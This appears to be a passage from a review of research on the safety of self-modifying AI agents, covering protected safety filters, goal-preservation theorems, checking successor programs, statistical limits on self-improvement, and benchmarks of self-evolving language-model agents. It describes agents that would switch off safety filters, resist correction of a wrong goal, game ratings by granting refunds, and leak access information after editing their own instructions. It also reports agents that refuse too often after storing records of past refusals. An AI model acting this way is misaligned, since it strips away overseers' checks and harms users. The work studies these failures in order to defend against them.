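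The most direct protection is to put the filter out of the agent's reach, for example in separate hardware. The filter is then part of the environment under Sutton and Barto's rule, like worn brakes. For robots that revise their own control software, *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping emergency stops, limits on force and speed, and authorization checks outside anything the robot can edit, because restoring an earlier version of the software can't reverse an injury. This is advice and not an experimental result, but the reasoning is sound. The difficulty, as with Anthropic's test environments, is proving that the agent can't reach the filter.

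A designer can also let the agent edit everything, provided each edit leaves the filter intact. Something then has to check each edit, and that check also needs protection. Alternatively, the designer can build an agent that would leave the filter alone even if it could remove it.

### Judging successors by present goals

Everitt and colleagues ask when an agent that can freely rewrite itself has no incentive to do so harmfully. In their model, each action consists of an ordinary action a and the policy π′ that will choose the next action. The answer depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

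Their example is a chess-playing agent whose text interface has a bug that lets the agent replace its own goal. If the agent judges the future by the goal it will have then, its best move is to install a goal that every outcome satisfies perfectly. After that, it has no reason to play well. If it judges by its present goal but predicts the future as though its present policy would stay in charge, it is indifferent to edits and may damage itself by accident. If it judges by its present goal and also predicts what its successor will do, it has a reason to leave the goal alone, because a successor that is content with any result would win fewer games. In this last case, the value of a choice is

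Q(h, a, π′) = E[u(h′) + γ Q(h′, π′(h′))]

Here h is the history so far, h′ is the history one step later, and u is the current utility function. The output π′(h′) consists of an action and the next policy.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if the first policy maximizes this value, every policy the agent later installs chooses actions that are just as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen. Installing a policy that would act worse after some possible observation lowers the expected utility, so an optimal agent installs a different one. The same argument then applies to each successor. The theorem has four conditions:

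- The first policy is exactly optimal.
- The agent knows what each edit will do.
- Edits make no difference to the utility function or to the agent's observations, except through its later actions.
- The result covers only histories that the agent's own choices lead to. A vehicle that never leaves the Dock could install the forward program.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved that an agent won't edit itself if it requires a strict gain from every edit. Everitt and colleagues drop this requirement. They regard the earlier result as showing only that some optimal policy is harmless, whereas theirs covers all optimal policies. This resembles the difference between viability and invariance.

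However, the theorem shows only that the agent keeps its goals, not that it is safe. Suppose a vehicle on the Road earns 1 for each step it begins outside Crash, with a discount factor of 0.9. The cautious program is worth 10 and the forward program 2.71, so the vehicle has no reason to install the forward program. But a vehicle rewarded for reaching the parcel on the Slide would keep a policy that crashes, and if it could, it would switch off a filter that kept it away from the parcel.

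Everitt and colleagues also point out that if designers specify the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. They add that an agent meant to learn its goals over time may change itself so that it stops learning, and that an agent may remove its own tendency to explore.

### Small errors that grow

No real agent is exactly optimal, and Tětek and colleagues show that the theorem fails without this condition. They consider an agent whose choices can each fall short of the best by up to ε in expected value. Utility is between 0 and 1 per step, so the agent can collect at most 1/(1 − γ) in total. After t steps in which it could have modified itself, the worst-case loss, up to a constant factor, is

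min { ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) }

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. When it chooses an edit now, it gives little weight to damage at a distant step t, so an error of ε now can permit damage of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ then. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss starts at 0.01 and could reach 1 after about 460 steps and the maximum of 100 after about 920.

An agent that optimizes perfectly but has inaccurate knowledge doesn't deteriorate in this way, because it never makes an edit that looks harmful given that knowledge. Its loss can still be large from the start. With errors of the same size, it can lose up to 2 out of 100 if its utility function is wrong, and up to 99.5 if its beliefs about the environment are wrong. The ability to modify itself doesn't increase these maximum losses.

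Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can deteriorate exponentially, so there can be no general guarantee that an almost optimal agent stays almost optimal. They don't claim that typical agents deteriorate this way, and their model includes nobody who could correct the agent.

### Checking a successor

If an agent's goals aren't enough to keep it safe, a separate checker could inspect each new program before it runs, but no checker can judge every program correctly. For example, a program could keep the vehicle on the Road while it carries out a calculation, one step at a time, and drive forward once the calculation ends. The vehicle would then crash if and only if the calculation ends. A checker that was always right about such programs could determine whether any given calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

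Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, is more general. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

The theorem doesn't apply to every restricted class of programs. If a program has k bits of memory and the world has n states, there are at most n·2ᵏ combinations of memory and world state, and the deletion procedure can determine which ones are safe. This is easy for the vehicle's six fixed policies. But a program with 300 bits of memory has more possible configurations than there are atoms in the observable universe, so checking them one by one is impractical. A proof may still be possible if the program's structure is simple enough.

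A checker can also reject every program it can't verify, which means it turns away some safe programs but never accepts an unsafe one. Similarly, the Gödel machine, a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that Everitt and colleagues discuss, rewrites its code only after proving that the change will improve its expected future utility.

Rice's theorem concerns what a program computes, not how its code is written. If every successor consists of the same filter around an arbitrary inner program, the checker only has to confirm that the filter's code is unchanged, which takes a simple comparison and no analysis of the inner program. This works only if the inner program can't alter the filter while it runs and the filter has a safe action ready in case the inner program takes too long.

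### Edits chosen on limited evidence

Many self-improving systems try an edit on some examples and keep it if the score improves, without proving anything about it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* when such a system remains able to learn from data.

They measure the flexibility of a family of predictors by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples to which the family can give every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. For predictors based on polynomials of degree d in one variable, it is d + 1. A more flexible family needs more data because more of its predictors can fit the examples by luck. In one of their examples, a learner raises the degree by one whenever this improves its score. Each family it uses has a finite VC dimension, but if the degree can rise without limit, the union of all the families it can reach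 has an infinite VC dimension.

The paper's main theorem shows that the learner has a guarantee that holds for every data distribution if and only if this union has a finite VC dimension. The union depends on which edits the learner would accept, so the guarantee depends on its editing policy as well as its present program.

To keep the union bounded, Wang and colleagues propose two tests for every edit. The new family must lie inside a larger family of limited capacity that the designers fixed in advance. The measured error on separate validation data must also fall by at least 2ε + τ, where, with high probability, every measurement is off by at most ε. The true error then falls by at least τ, even if the measurements before and after the edit are each off by ε. This also limits the number of edits. If the error starts at 30% and the best achievable error is 10%, a τ of 1 percentage point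 allows at most 20 edits.

These results apply to prediction from independent examples drawn from a fixed distribution. An agent whose actions affect what it observes next doesn't meet this assumption, and being able to learn does not guarantee safe behaviour. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that large neural networks often learn well where worst-case theory offers no guarantee.

Like a filter, the two tests are vulnerable because a learner that can edit them may gain by weakening them. Wang and colleagues suggest making the tests permanent, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every edit of the tests to preserve the limit on capacity. Whatever protects the tests also needs protection, and they don't claim to have solved that problem.

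Wei and colleagues derive a similar rule for agents that revise their harness, meaning the instructions, memory, tools and other software around a language model. The model itself stays the same. In each of T rounds, the agent compares up to K candidates with its current version on m fresh tasks. It accepts a candidate only if the candidate's measured error is lower by more than

√(2 ln(KT/δ) / m)

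With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted candidate is then a real improvement. This guarantee needs a lot of data. For five candidates in each of 100 rounds and a δ of 5%, the required margin is 13.6 percentage points with 1,000 fresh tasks per round. Lowering the margin to 1 point takes about 184,000 fresh tasks per round. The guarantee doesn't cover two existing systems that Wei and colleagues mention, because those systems reuse tasks during their search.

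The rule also covers only the average over past task types, so a revision can pass while making the agent worse at one of them. If each of 50 revisions may raise the error on an old task by 1 percentage point, the total increase could be 50 points.

### Staying open to correction

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), a later position paper, argues that testing a self-modifying agent's current behavior isn't enough, because the agent must also remain "teachable". A teachable agent can still take in corrections and generalize from them after any permitted sequence of edits. An agent that gradually reduced the weight its learning rule gives to human feedback, for example, could keep performing well while each correction changed it less.

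The paper includes a small experiment on an artificial classification task. One learner stopped training when the total size of its training steps reached a set limit, and another continued to 2.4 times that limit. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the gap between test and training loss was 0.030 for the first and 0.058 for the second. Wang and colleagues then gave both learners the same correction, which raised accuracy on related examples by 0.50 percentage points for the first and 0.44 for the second.

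That difference is much smaller than the stated uncertainties of 0.39 and 0.33 points. Also, neither learner rewrote itself; one just trained longer than the other. The experiment is thus very weak evidence about self-modifying agents, and the case for teachability depends on the argument.

Wang and colleagues recommend giving the agent a fixed set of corrections after it has modified itself and measuring how much it changes. Developers could run this test without predicting the agent's future policy. But like the penalties for lost abilities, the test measures only what is still possible, and a teachable agent can do harm until somebody corrects it. Wang and colleagues also recommend rejecting edits that make the agent too hard to correct, and keeping the mechanism that rejects them where the agent cannot edit it.

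### Language-model agents that learn from experience

Some language-model agents already change their own policies by saving notes, writing tools or rearranging the steps of their work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests how such changes affect safety. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through software problems for three rounds and saved strategies as it went. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the saved strategies available, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights had not changed, but the saved strategies had become part of what determined its next action.

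Another system spent 20 rounds optimizing its workflow for coding tasks, and its refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow, which looked harmless, made three independent attempts at each task and then combined them in a selection step. That step sometimes chose a more detailed answer, which could be the more harmful one when the request was harmful.

Simple remedies helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent that its notes were for reference only, its refusal rate rose to 66.9%. Adding a safety reminder to the selection step raised the other system's refusal rate to 13.1%.

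Safety can decline gradually or suddenly. Models that trained themselves on tasks they had generated became steadily less safe over 200 steps. A simulated customer-service agent was stable at first but much less safe by round 60. In the preceding ten rounds, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to associate refunds with good ratings. This was a single simulation with ten test questions at each check, so it shows only that a sudden change can happen.

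*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that a loss of 1% per generation compounds to about 40% after 50 generations. This figure is not a measurement, and the customer-service agent shows that losses can be uneven. The survey also argues that safety measures reduce performance, so selection for performance tends to remove them unless safety is also a criterion. The same kind of selection favoured the vehicle that crashed while reaching for the parcel.

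*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found, in experiments of up to 800 steps, that agents became less safe even when they learned from harmless tasks. Giving the agents records of past refusals reduced unsafe behaviour but also made them refuse too often.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-modifying agent with a copy that could not modify itself, because comparing an agent before and after many edits doesn't show which edit caused a failure. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with 89 files of emails, calendars, finances and other records. Each self-modifying agent could edit one part of its software: its standing instructions, its handling of memory, or its tools. After a series of ordinary tasks, *SEABench* turned self-modification off and tested both copies on new tasks, all of which an agent could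 complete safely. In one illustration, an agent changed its instructions in response to feedback on an earlier task and later disclosed access information that the recipient didn't need, whereas its unmodified copy didn't disclose it.

Das and colleagues tested the models Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. The self-modifying agents completed more tasks in all but one combination of model and editable part. In every combination, they also had safety failures that the researchers traced to earlier edits, while the unmodified copies stayed safe.

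However, the researchers deliberately searched for such cases. They kept safety tests that an unmodified agent had passed, then revised the tasks up to five times to find ones where the modified agent failed. Language models judged the results. The benchmark is good evidence that ordinary tasks can lead current agents to make edits that later cause harm, but it can't show how often this happens in normal use.

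Das and colleagues also found that the agents' written reasoning differed after self-modification, and that a monitor that read this reasoning could prevent unsafe behaviour with few false alarms. The monitor responds to the agent's present policy, so it doesn't need to predict future edits. But like a safety filter, it must stay outside the files that the agent can edit.
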